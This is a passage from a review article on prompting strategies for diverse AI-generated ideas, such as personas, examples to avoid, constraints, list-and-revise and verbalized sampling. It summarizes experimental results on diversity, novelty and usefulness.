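If ideas tend to resemble the example, a far-fetched example might produce more interesting ones. Chang and Li recommend examples that are impossible in reality, such as a motor driven by magic power, but they did not test them. In the plastic-bottle test, the example was a bottle that dispenses yarn, which is hardly an everyday use, yet novelty did not rise. This is weak evidence that a far-fetched example isn't enough, because Haase and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary one.

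These experiments also don't compare several varied examples with a single one. Research on people suggests that variety would help, and it should also help if the model uses the examples to infer what kind of list the user wants. If models mostly copy, though, six examples would make the ideas cluster around six points instead of one, and everyone who used the prompt would get the same clusters.

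The evidence is better for giving each request its own example. For each of 100 student ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten products that solve the same problem in a different way, then kept one of the ten at random. The resulting pool had a diversity score of 0.739, compared with 0.679 for the plain prompt and 0.773 for the students. The example supplies a problem, and the instruction rules out the student's solution. The gain follows from the same entropy identity as the gain from varied personas, because the context differs between requests. However, much of the variety comes from the students, and the method needs one human idea for every machine idea it keeps.

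### Examples of what to avoid

A prompt can also include examples for the model to move away from. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on alternative uses, slogans and short stories. Each model first gave 150 answers in separate requests. In a second round, each request included one or more of the earlier answers and asked for a new one that stood out from them.

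Two other methods used no examples. One only asked for an answer that would stand out from others the model might give. The other first had the model plan five broad directions, then divided the requests equally among them and added the same instruction.

The table shows how many ideas each method needed, on average, to match how evenly all 150 answers to the plain prompt were spread across different kinds of idea.

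| What each request contained | Ideas needed |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to stand out | 17.9 |
| The same three earlier ideas in every request | 23.6 |
| One earlier idea, or two or three, varying between requests | 6.6–7.2 |
| One of the five planned directions | 7.4 |

Listing ideas to avoid worked well when the ideas differed between requests. When every request listed the same three, the model needed more ideas than with no examples. Answers moved away from the shared examples, but apparently toward the same few alternatives. This also limits the value of a popular prompt that bans a fixed list of clichés, since everyone who uses it may get the same second choices.

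Even varied examples use many more tokens, because they have to be generated first. With GPT-5.4, requests that included three earlier ideas used 3.7 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, counting both rounds, while the planned directions used 1.6 times as many. Both methods raised the average distance between ideas by 0.17. With Claude, the planned directions raised it by 0.25 and the best method with examples by 0.21. Quality scores did not fall when the prompt asked for answers that stood out, but all of these scores were automatic.

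Some prompts add to the list of ideas to avoid as the model generates more. A template in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists recently accepted ideas and, separately, near-duplicates that the model should avoid. Some prompts in *IDEAFix* instead have the model list ideas, sort them into categories and then look for ideas outside those categories. Excluding whole categories should remove more of the default answers than banning individual ideas, since the model can't comply by offering a close variant.

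### When an example is worth including

The evidence slightly favours including good examples when one person wants a few solid ideas. They may raise purchase intent by about three points, and the loss of diversity would hardly be noticeable in a short list.

A shared example is a worse choice for a team that combines answers from many sessions, because it pushes every session in the same direction. The team would do better to give each session a different problem to solve or different earlier ideas to avoid. If the team has no ideas yet, planning a few broad directions takes less work than generating examples first.

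Someone who needs an example only to show the format could take it from an unrelated topic. If the task is to list ideas for flying cars, a sample entry about kitchen tools would show the length and level of detail without suggesting a way to fly, and anything copied from it would be easy to spot. These experiments did not test this approach, and describing the format in words may work just as well.

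## Asking for unusual ideas, setting constraints and working in steps

A prompt can also ask for unusual ideas directly, without a persona or an example. It can add a requirement that rules out the usual answers, or tell the model to work in stages. In the plastic-bottle test, telling models to avoid obvious ideas or to think across other fields raised novelty, but the test did not establish how such instructions affect diversity.

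### Short requests and elaborate methods

Florian Carichon and colleagues built *IDEAFix* to compare plain requests with the methods that consultants and engineers use to break people's habits of thought. They wrote 81 briefs, from designing an irrigation system to writing messages for a political campaign. Each brief had seven versions, one neutral and six with an added adjective. They combined each version with 25 prompts and ran every combination three times on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

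Two prompts were controls that only asked for as many creative solutions as possible. Nineteen followed established methods, including brainstorming, design thinking (which starts from users' needs), TRIZ (a system for resolving engineering contradictions), SCAMPER (a checklist of ways to alter a product) and C-K theory (which moves back and forth between concepts and knowledge). The researchers wrote the other four specifically for language models.

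All the scores are automatic. The novelty of an idea $y$ is its distance from the nearest idea in a reference set $C$,

$$\text{novelty}(y)=\min_{c\in C}\,\big[1-\cos(y,c)\big],$$

where $C$ contains the ideas that the control prompts produced for the neutral brief. Novelty here therefore means distance from what models offer by default, which may not be what a person would find surprising. Diversity is the average distance between each idea in a list and its nearest neighbour in the same list. The table gives averages over the five models for a selection of the prompts.

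| Prompt | Quantity | Diversity | Novelty | Novelty of the best five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, first wording | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Control, second wording | 19.2 | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
| Brainstorming, third wording | 30.3 | 0.438 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| C-K theory, first wording | 10.1 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.555 |
| TRIZ, second wording | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| Design thinking, first wording | 13.9 | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.551 |
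| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| Short request for wild ideas | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| Short request to leave the usual categories | 24.1 | 0.453 | 0.499 | 0.607 |

No prompt was best on every measure. Brainstorming produced the most ideas, C-K theory the most diverse lists and TRIZ the highest average novelty. The short request for wild ideas came second on average novelty and first on the novelty of its best five ideas, and its lists were nearly as long as the control lists. Apart from format instructions, it contains little more than a request to "go beyond obvious answers" and include wild, futuristic or playful directions. The design-thinking prompts are several times as long.

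Carichon and colleagues' full results are weaker than their claim that prompts based on every method beat the controls. The design-thinking prompt in the table scored slightly below both controls on novelty, and their significance tests found little or no improvement from design thinking, C-K theory or SCAMPER. Different wordings of the same method also scored quite differently, so the method may matter less than a few phrases in the prompt. The researchers suspect that words such as "wild" and "unconventional" account for most of the improvement. That's plausible, since the best brainstorming prompt also asks for "bold, unconventional, even absurd solutions", but nobody tested the prompts without those words.

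List length distorts two of the columns. Adding an idea to a list can bring the other ideas' nearest neighbours closer but never move them further away, so the diversity score favours short lists and gives the ten-idea C-K answers an advantage over the 24-idea controls. The score for the best five ideas favours long lists, because there are more ideas to choose from. The short requests are the cleanest comparison, because their lists are almost as long as those from the first control. They made real but modest gains, raising diversity by 0.02 to 0.03 and novelty by 0.03 to 0.06.

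The added adjectives were traditional, atypical or surprising for the topic, and each type had a positive and a negative version. Surprising adjectives raised novelty and lowered diversity, and the surprising negative ones produced the most novel ideas. Atypical adjectives raised novelty about as much as surprising ones ($p=0.69$ for the difference).

Part of this novelty gain comes from the way the score works. Asking for a melancholy irrigation system, for example, instead of just an irrigation system will move the ideas further from the reference set even if the model has become no more inventive. The loss of diversity is easier to believe, because every idea in the list has to fit the same adjective.

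### Two procedures called chain of thought

"Chain of thought" originally meant asking a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, which helps with mathematics and logic. In research on idea generation, the term covers two procedures. With a *think-first* prompt, the model reasons about the problem and then lists ideas. With a *list-and-revise* prompt, it writes short titles, changes them so that they differ from one another, and then writes full ideas.

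Suppose somebody wants four ideas for fitness products and uses a think-first prompt, which tells the model to consider who exercises, where they do it and what stops them before listing anything. In this invented example, the model writes that people are short of time, get bored and forget. It then proposes a seven-minute workout app, a wristband that reminds people to move, a skipping rope that counts jumps and a dumbbell that logs lifts. The reasoning is sensible, but another session would probably follow much the same reasoning and produce similar ideas.

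With a list-and-revise prompt, the model might begin with the same four products as bare titles and then change them.

| Draft title | Title after revision |
|---|---|
| Skipping rope that counts jumps | Skipping rope that counts jumps |
| Dumbbell that logs lifts | Garden tools weighted for strength training |
| Wristband that reminds people to move | Stair-climbing league for an apartment building |
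| Seven-minute workout app | Coat with elastic bands sewn into the sleeves |

All four drafts count something, time something or send reminders, and that is visible only once they stand side by side. The model then writes a description of each revised title. In an ordinary list, each idea depends only on the ideas before it. In a revision, the new version of idea $k$ comes from

$$p(y'_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n,\,y'_1,\dots,y'_{k-1}),$$

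where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the drafts and the primes mark revised ideas. Even the first idea can therefore change in response to the last. Deng and colleagues add that a title contains few words, so it gives the model less to repeat than a developed idea would.

Most of the evidence suggests that asking a model to think before it proposes ideas doesn't help. In the plastic-bottle test, the think-first prompt left novelty unchanged. The design-thinking prompts in *IDEAFix* similarly have the model think first, by analysing users' frustrations and restating the problem. Their four versions scored between 0.464 and 0.477 for novelty, about the same as the controls, and produced 14 or 15 ideas, compared with 19 or 24 for the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, and its sessions opened with nearly identical fitness products. A likely reason is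 that the model draws its reasoning from its usual distribution, so thinking first won't make sessions differ if they all start from the same thoughts.

### List-and-revise on fitness products

Deng and colleagues tested list-and-revise in a second experiment on fitness products, with GPT-4o and with people. They adapted a prompt by De Freitas and colleagues that asks for 30 short titles, then a check that the ideas are bold and different, then a paragraph on each. Their version asks for ten titles and one-sentence descriptions. They ran it with no persona and with the random personas from their earlier experiment.

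For the human version, the researchers recruited new participants, who wrote ten short summaries, such as "pickleball", on one page. They then saw all ten again with instructions to make them more distinct and creative. After the researchers removed very short answers and people who spent too long on other screens, 83 participants remained, so the comparison uses 83 sessions, or 830 ideas, in every condition.

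| Condition | Category combinations in 830 ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.020 |
| People, list-and-revise | 184 | 1.035 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 85 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, list-and-revise | 152 | 1.354 |
| GPT-4o, random personas | 190 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, random personas and list-and-revise | 240 | 1.067 |

List-and-revise raised GPT-4o's total from 85 combinations to 152, still well below the human total. Adding random personas raised it to 240, 22% more than people produced. List-and-revise alone added 67 combinations to the plain prompt's total, personas alone added 105, and the two together added 155, so each strategy kept most of its gain when combined with the other. Deng and colleagues predicted this, reasoning that personas spread out the starting points of sessions while list-and-revise widens each session.

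The best prompt depends on how many sessions someone will run. Based on the slopes in the last column, a session of ten ideas covers about 15 categories with list-and-revise alone, 12.6 with a persona added and 12.2 with the plain prompt. List-and-revise without a persona is therefore best for one person running a single session. The combined prompt produces a list about as varied as the plain prompt's, and its advantage appears only when someone pools lists from several sessions.

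The result holds on newer models. Across all 99 sessions, the combined method produced 274 combinations on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 263 on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 208 from 99 people. List-and-revise alone produced 135 and 144, respectively. Its effect on the variety of first ideas varied by model. The number of categories in ten first ideas hardly changed on GPT-4o (from 8.7 to 9.3), fell on Gemini (from 9.1 to 7.1) and nearly doubled on GPT-5.6 Sol (from 4.2 to 8.3), still far below the human figure of 14.3.

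The claim that the combination beats people is based on category counts. On the embedding measure that compares each idea with the average of the others, people scored 11.6, while the combination scored 10.1 on GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.3 on Gemini. Some of that gap probably comes from wording.

#### What the revision step contributes

The explanation may not hold, at least for GPT-4o. The list-and-revise prompt ends with an instruction to return only the final ten ideas, in a structured format, with no other text. GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before it answers, so if it followed that instruction, it never wrote the draft titles and had nothing to revise. Its gain would then come from the other differences between the conditions: it wrote all ten ideas in one answer instead of one per request, and it was told from the start that they had to be bold and different from one another.

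A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten finished ideas from each of its earlier sessions and asked for bolder, more different versions, so this time it had ideas to revise.

| GPT-4o condition | Before revision | After revising finished ideas | Single list-and-revise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona: combinations | 85 | 103 | 152 |
| No persona: slope | 1.023 | 1.105 | 1.354 |
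| Random personas: combinations | 190 | 203 | 240 |
| Random personas: slope | 0.875 | 0.930 | 1.067 |

Revising finished ideas produced about a quarter of the gain that the single prompt did, and with personas the rise in slope could be chance ($p=0.18$). Deng and colleagues would reply that full sentences hold a model to its original ideas more tightly than titles do, and the experiment can't rule that out. The experiment also lacks an obvious comparison, a single request for ten different ideas with no steps. If that did as well as list-and-revise, the steps would be unnecessary on GPT-4o. The same might not be true of the reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they can draft and revise before they print anything.

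The procedure didn't help the human participants. Their slope barely moved, and the drop from 196 combinations to 184 disappeared when the researchers compared repeated samples of ten people. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the same difficulty that people have in ignoring examples. But the participants had weaker instructions than the model. The survey told them they could simply add detail to any idea that already felt unique, and someone paid to fill in ten boxes may well do only that. A determined product designer might get more from the exercise than these online participants did.

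### An early ranking of 35 prompts

Much of list-and-revise's reputation comes from *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, which Meincke and colleagues published in January 2024. The paper compared 35 prompts on GPT-4, using the same student-product brief as Terwiesch and colleagues. Each prompt produced 100 ideas in each of ten sessions, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity of the ideas within each session. Lower similarity means more variety.

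| Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Student ideas, for comparison | 0.243 |
| List-and-revise | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Instruction to think boldly | 0.371 |
| Offer of a tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to switch the model off | 0.375 |
| Plain prompt | 0.377 |
| Boring person | 0.383 |
| Harvard Business Review article on brainstorming | 0.387 |
| Stanford article on design thinking | 0.392 |
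| Combined and selected ideas from several sessions | 0.393 |
| Entrepreneur | 0.406 |
| Information on how similar earlier ideas were | 0.432 |

Nearly all the prompts scored between 0.35 and 0.43, but list-and-revise scored far from the rest. Tips, threats and a request to think boldly changed the score by less than 0.01, and pasting in an article on how to brainstorm made ideas slightly more alike.

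The list-and-revise prompt was also the only one of these prompts that ran on a different model. GPT-4's original version couldn't hold enough text for the procedure, so Meincke and colleagues used a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Terwiesch and colleagues later gave a slightly newer GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary prompt for the same task, and its ideas had an average similarity of 0.244. They drew their sample from 20 batches, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for list-and-revise. Even so, the newer model probably explains a large part of the gap between list-and-revise and the other prompts.

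In a separate, fairer test in the same paper, Meincke and colleagues ran the plain prompt and list-and-revise on the same GPT-4 Turbo preview until each session held about 1,200 ideas. The list-and-revise ideas were less alike for roughly the first 750, after which the difference vanished. Over the whole run, 11.7% of the list-and-revise ideas repeated an earlier one, compared with 13.8% for the plain prompt. List-and-revise still did better, as in the ranking, but by much less. Even this advantage may be slightly too large, because the researchers discarded the 15% or so of list-and-revise runs where the model judged its drafts bold enough and left them alone, and a user who types the same prompt would get those runs too.

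The ranking also allows a small test of whether extra demands in a prompt make the ideas more varied. Three of the prompts described an entrepreneur, an extremely creative entrepreneur and Steve Jobs, respectively, and asked for the most novel ideas the world has ever seen. Each had four further versions with added demands, such as that the ideas be good, or bold, or diverse and bold. Ten of these twelve versions gave ideas more alike than the original prompt did, one tied and one was better by 0.001. The differences are only a few hundredths, but their direction is consistent enough to count against adding such demands.

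This seems to conflict with *IDEAFix*, where words like "wild" helped, but the two experiments measure different things. *IDEAFix* found its largest gains in distance from the model's usual ideas, while the ranking measures how far the ideas are from each other. Asking for bold ideas may well make a whole list less ordinary without making it more varied.

### Constraints, sonnets and bolder ideas

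Terwiesch and colleagues repeated list-and-revise on GPT-4o along with other strategies for raising diversity, this time using the same model throughout. They compared random samples of 100 ideas per strategy. The score is one minus the average similarity, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Strategy on GPT-4o | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| Different student persona in each session | 0.757 |
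| New solutions to problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| Different functional constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| List-and-revise | 0.698 |
| Different Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 |
| Plain prompt | 0.679 |
| Each idea made bolder, twice | 0.575 |

List-and-revise gained only 0.019 over the plain prompt, far less than the near doubling of combinations in the fitness experiment. The difference in measures can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o's list-and-revise ideas also scored much better than its plain ones on both of Deng and colleagues' embedding measures. The difference in baselines is a more likely explanation. The plain prompt for student products already asked for ideas in batches, while the plain fitness prompt asked for one at a time. If writing ideas together produces much of the gain, list-and-revise has less to add when the plain prompt already asks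 for batches.

The constraints did far better. Each of 20 sessions received one extra requirement, for example that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, or must work without electricity or batteries. In the ideal case, a constraint $c$ removes every idea that violates it and rescales the rest:

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ satisfies }c]}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf 1[y'\text{ satisfies }c]}.$$

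A constraint changes almost nothing if the products the model usually proposes already meet it. A model asked for stackable products can still propose desk organizers, which are easy to make stackable. If the product must fit inside a walnut shell, the model has to propose something else. Giving each session a different requirement of this kind leads the sessions to different products.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with five sets of constraints, from near-trivial to impossible. The table shows how much more similar the ideas were to one another than the students' ideas were. For the plain prompt, the difference is about 0.09.

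| Set of constraints | Example | Extra similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Must come in more than one colour | 0.053 |
| Practical | Must recharge over USB-C | 0.082 |
| Demanding | Must be edible or food-safe | 0.044 |
| Extreme | Must work at the summit of Mount Everest | 0.018 |
| Surreal | Must run on happiness | 0.040 |

The extreme constraints left the smallest gap to the students of any set of constraints or personas tested. The practical ones hardly helped, perhaps because a demand for USB-C charging suits the gadgets that GPT-4o already tends to suggest. When nothing physical could meet the requirements, they stopped working as a filter and the ideas became more alike again. If constraints worked only as filters, the mild ones should have helped least, but they clearly beat the practical ones.

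Random material in a prompt makes ideas more varied only if it is relevant to the task. A sonnet doesn't make one student product fit better than another, but a constraint such as a persona's needs does.

Randomness also has to differ between sessions, and asking for bolder ideas did not achieve this. GPT-4o made each of 100 ideas bolder, then repeated the step on the results. The final ideas had a diversity of 0.575, lower than with the plain prompt, and many of the products were now scented. GPT-4o apparently made every product bolder in the same few ways.

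A little geometry shows how modest the shared addition has to be. Treat each idea as a vector of length 1, with cosine $s$ between any two, and add to every idea the same vector of length $c$ at right angles to all of them. The new cosine is

$$s'=\frac{s+c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

If the ideas began as alike as GPT-4o's plain ones ($s=0.321$), reaching the final similarity of 0.425 takes $c\approx0.43$, so a shared ingredient less than half as large as the original idea is enough to cause the whole loss. This would also explain why "bolder" worked badly here but did no harm in list-and-revise, where the model sees the whole list and has to make the ideas differ from each other. Giving every idea a scent would break that instruction.

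These experiments measured the diversity of the ideas for envelopes and mountaintops but not their novelty. The constraints also need several sessions to work as they did here, because a single chat with one constraint produces 100 variations on one theme, such as products that fold flat.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several answers and attaches a probability to each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. A version in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tells the model to sample its answers at random from the full distribution.

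The aim is to avoid drawing from a distribution where one answer dominates. In the earlier example of asking for a metaphor about time, most answers were a river and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. If the model instead listed five metaphors with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, picking by those weights would give an effective number of about 4.4, even if every session returned the same list. The stated probabilities only have to be less lopsided than the model's actual behaviour. They needn't be accurate, and a model has no obvious way to read off its real ones. However, if every session did return the same list, a hundred users would still share only five metaphors.

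It is less clear whether the probabilities add anything to the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers at once, on questions with many possible answers. The table shows the share of possible answers a model covered when it could give up to 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers, in the user's message | 92.4% | 92.8% |
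| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Ask for all answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other, and the original version of the method covered fewer answers than a plain request for all of them. The benefit probably comes from asking for a list, since models avoid repeating what they have just written, as in West and Potts's random-number test. However, questions with a checkable set of answers are very different from brainstorming, and coverage doesn't measure how novel an answer is.

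*Gacha Decoding* describes another way to split the work. The model first writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, and a separate request then turns the plan into a full answer at the normal temperature. This limits the risk of garbled text to a line or two. Like list-and-revise, this method settles the direction of an idea before the details, but the variety comes from chance instead of an instruction to make the ideas different.

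Prompts of this kind do not recover all the variety that models lose in post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on open-ended questions with models from three families, collecting four answers per request over 32 requests. It compared ordinary post-trained models with versions where the researchers had restored some layers to their state before post-training, using the same verbalized-sampling prompt for both. The restored models gave more diverse answers in all three families and kept their precision high.

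## Whether the new ideas are also deeper and more useful

Most experiments on prompts measure novelty, category spread or diversity but not usefulness, and many don't measure depth either. A prompt could therefore score well while producing thin or unusable ideas. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, point out that novel ideas with no value are arbitrary or incoherent, while valuable ideas are only incremental if they aren't novel.

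### Why prompts rarely make ideas deeper

The more ideas a model fits into an answer of a given length, the less room it has to develop each one. In an answer of about 1,500 words, ten ideas get 150 words each and fifty ideas get 30. Brainstorming prompts usually ask for as many ideas as possible, and their format instructions often limit the length of each idea. The plastic-bottle prompts required one line per idea, and the prompts in *IDEAFix* allow two sentences at most. In the flying-car test, depth never scored above 3.5 out of 10.

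The model may affect depth more than the strategy does. On one task in *Creativity Benchmark*, an OpenAI judge model gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 2.55 out of 5 for elaboration and DeepSeek Reasoner a perfect 5, although both got full marks for quantity and category spread. Part of that gap may be due to length, since automatic judges tend to reward longer answers. None of the prompt experiments described so far measured depth while varying only the number of ideas, so it is unclear how quickly depth falls as a list grows.

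Longer entries also don't help much if the ideas repeat. The probability of getting idea $y$ with explanation $d$ is

$$p(y,d\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(d\mid x,y).$$

If two sessions both produce the idea of a fitness wristband, their explanations also come from the same distribution, so both will probably describe sensors, reminders and an app. Asking for a paragraph instead of a line then gives each user more to read but adds little to the pool of ideas.

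### Developing an idea after choosing it

Users can get around the length limit by asking for short titles first and developing only the promising ones. List-and-revise starts with titles, but Deng and colleagues asked for one-sentence descriptions, and Terwiesch and colleagues tested their version only for diversity. The evidence on depth comes instead from experiments in which people developed ideas with a model's help.

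*FlexMind* (2025) describes a tool in which people build trees of ideas by finding a drawback in an idea and then a way around it. People using a simpler baseline tool recorded 49% of their ideas without developing them. With FlexMind, the longest chain of development averaged 2.37 steps instead of 1.59, and people explored about as many separate ideas (5.55 against 5.95). They submitted 68 high-quality ideas, compared with 21 in the baseline. Each extra step in a chain was associated with a 0.59-point higher overall score for the idea, though people may have spent more steps on ideas that were already good.

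*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 486 people looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. In one condition, people wrote an idea of at most ten words and GPT-4.1 developed it. In another, GPT-4.1 used analogies with other fields to suggest alternatives, the person chose one, and the model asked questions to help them develop it. One person went from using car cameras for video calls to a system for detecting threats, after the model mentioned that the cameras work in the dark.

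Four experts from a carmaker's innovation department scored each idea for originality and usefulness. Average scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher than those of people who worked alone when the model developed the idea, and 0.36 higher when it asked questions. People who chatted freely with GPT-4.1 did no better than those who worked alone. Because Maier and colleagues averaged originality and usefulness into one score, the results don't show which of the two improved.

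Ideas developed by the model were 0.76 standard deviations less diverse than those from the question condition, as one would expect if the model adds similar explanations to different starting points. In a sample of conversations, 90% of people accepted the model's version without adding anything. When people did more of the development themselves, the ideas were more diverse ($r=0.28$) but not reliably better.

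### Student ideas against GPT-4's

If willingness to buy counts as usefulness, Terwiesch and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between people and a model. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the 200 student products and 46.4% for the products GPT-4 proposed when prompted without examples. The students' products were rated more novel, at 40.6% compared with 36.7% for GPT-4's. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

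The students wrote half of the 400 ideas in the study but only 5 of the 40 with the highest purchase intent. GPT-4's modest lead in average purchase intent may be enough to explain this imbalance, though Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that the model is especially good at producing top-tier ideas. If the scores in every pool followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 7.5 points, the published averages, including the one for the prompt with examples, would put about 5 student ideas in the top 40. With a standard deviation of 10 points, there would be about 8.

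GPT-4's ideas might also have scored higher because GPT-4 writes better sales pitches. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style, which lengthened them from an average of 63 words to 82. A new panel rated the originals and the rewritten versions, and nobody saw both versions of an idea. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3), so style probably accounts for well under half of the six-point gap. The students were MBA candidates trained in pitching, so GPT-4's rewriting might help people without that training more. The result also suggests that adding words without adding content doesn't make people more willing to buy, even though it raises automated novelty scores.

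The same test shows that the ratings are noisy. The scores of the original and rewritten versions correlated at only 0.53. If rewriting left the quality of each idea unchanged, only about half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between ideas, and some of the top 40 ranked there by chance.

Terwiesch and colleagues also split the ideas at the median on purchase intent and on novelty. The 200 student ideas and the 200 GPT-4 ideas included the same number that were above the median on both. GPT-4 had more ideas that were appealing but familiar, and the students had more that were novel but unappealing. Being above the median doesn't make an idea exceptional, so this tie is weak evidence about exceptional ideas.

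Student ideas that were further from anything GPT-4 proposed tended to appeal less to buyers, with purchase intent about 2.9 points lower for each extra 0.1 of cosine distance to the nearest GPT-4 idea. Distance had no detectable effect on rated novelty. That is a reason for caution about *IDEAFix*, which measures novelty as distance from the nearest default idea, since people may not find an idea surprising just because a model didn't suggest it.

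### What novelty costs in usefulness

In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models for new features for ten products, such as a backpack or a desk, using two prompts. One prompt supplied a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus, and asked for a feature based on one of its properties. The other asked for an unmet need and a feature that addresses it. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in one or two plain sentences, and about a thousand people rated them online.

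The correlations between novelty and usefulness depend heavily on what "useful" means. The table also includes ratings from Terwiesch and colleagues and from *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which covers answers to the Alternate Uses Task.

| Study | Quality that raters judged | Correlation with originality or novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Feasible with current technology | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Useful | −0.08 |
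| Liu and colleagues | Worth investing in | +0.23 |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | Likely to be bought | −0.08 |
| *CreativityNeuro* | Useful (uses for objects) | −0.49 |

More novel product ideas are much less feasible but almost as useful and appealing. More novel uses for objects are less useful, perhaps because an object such as a fork is already good at what people use it for and a surprising use is usually worse, whereas a product idea has no established use to be compared with.

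Correlations across ideas don't show the effect of deliberately pushing for novelty. *CreativityNeuro* tested this by adjusting a model's weights instead of its prompt, and the answers became more original but less useful. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness improved by 15%, but that gain could be due to chance ($p=0.18$).

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the random sources made people's ideas more original but didn't help the models on average. Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 benefited, and only when the source was far from the product. This qualifies the plastic-bottle result, where cross-domain cues raised automated novelty scores, although that study compared the cues with a plain prompt, not one about unmet needs.

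The random sources also affected how useful people's most original ideas were. Among the top tenth for originality, human ideas based on needs were about as useful as the models' ideas. Those based on random sources were equally original but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale. One person, given a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

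Raters found the models' ideas more original than people's under both prompts, unlike in the comparison of GPT-4 with the students. Liu and colleagues tested newer models and recruited ordinary online participants instead of MBA students, and either difference could explain the reversal.

In research proposals, originality similarly conflicts with feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt with four multi-step systems for developing proposals, over 40 topics. One of the four, the paper's own system CAR, builds a network of concepts from published papers and then develops an idea over several rounds. Three model judges scored originality (O) and feasibility (F) from 1 to 10.

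| Method | GPT-5.4: O | GPT-5.4: F | GLM-5.2: O | GLM-5.2: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.60 | 3.76 |
| Research Ideation Agent | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.29 | 5.39 |
| CAR | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.89 | 4.59 |

No method came first on both novelty and feasibility, but CAR beat the single prompt on both with each model, so a plain request can leave room to improve the two together. The trade-off appears mainly among methods that have already made those gains. These scores are weak evidence about individual ideas, because the judges' originality scores correlated with expert ratings at only 0.36 to 0.38.

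*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports an exception. Its method looks for research directions that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of, and its ideas received the highest average ratings for both novelty and feasibility. The raters had postgraduate degrees, but there were only 40 reviews of ten ideas per method, so the result needs a larger test.

### When the best idea matters more than the average

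A company that will develop only one product doesn't care much about the average idea. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 good ones. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. If that distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quality of the best of $n$ independent ideas is

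$$E[\text{best}]=\mu+\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly, from 1.16 for 5 ideas to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose a safe prompt produces ideas with a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and an adventurous prompt produces ideas with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12.

| Number of ideas | Best idea, safe prompt | Best idea, adventurous prompt |
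|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| 20 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| 100 | 70.1 | 75.1 |

With five ideas the two prompts are practically tied. With a hundred, the adventurous prompt wins by five points despite its lower average.

Diversity affects the expected best idea in two ways. First, it changes the number of draws, because a duplicate isn't a new draw. If only 20 of the safe prompt's 100 ideas are distinct, its expected best falls from 70.1 to 64.9. Real pools can be much more repetitive. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), only 200 of 4,000 ideas generated on a topic were not near-copies of earlier ones.

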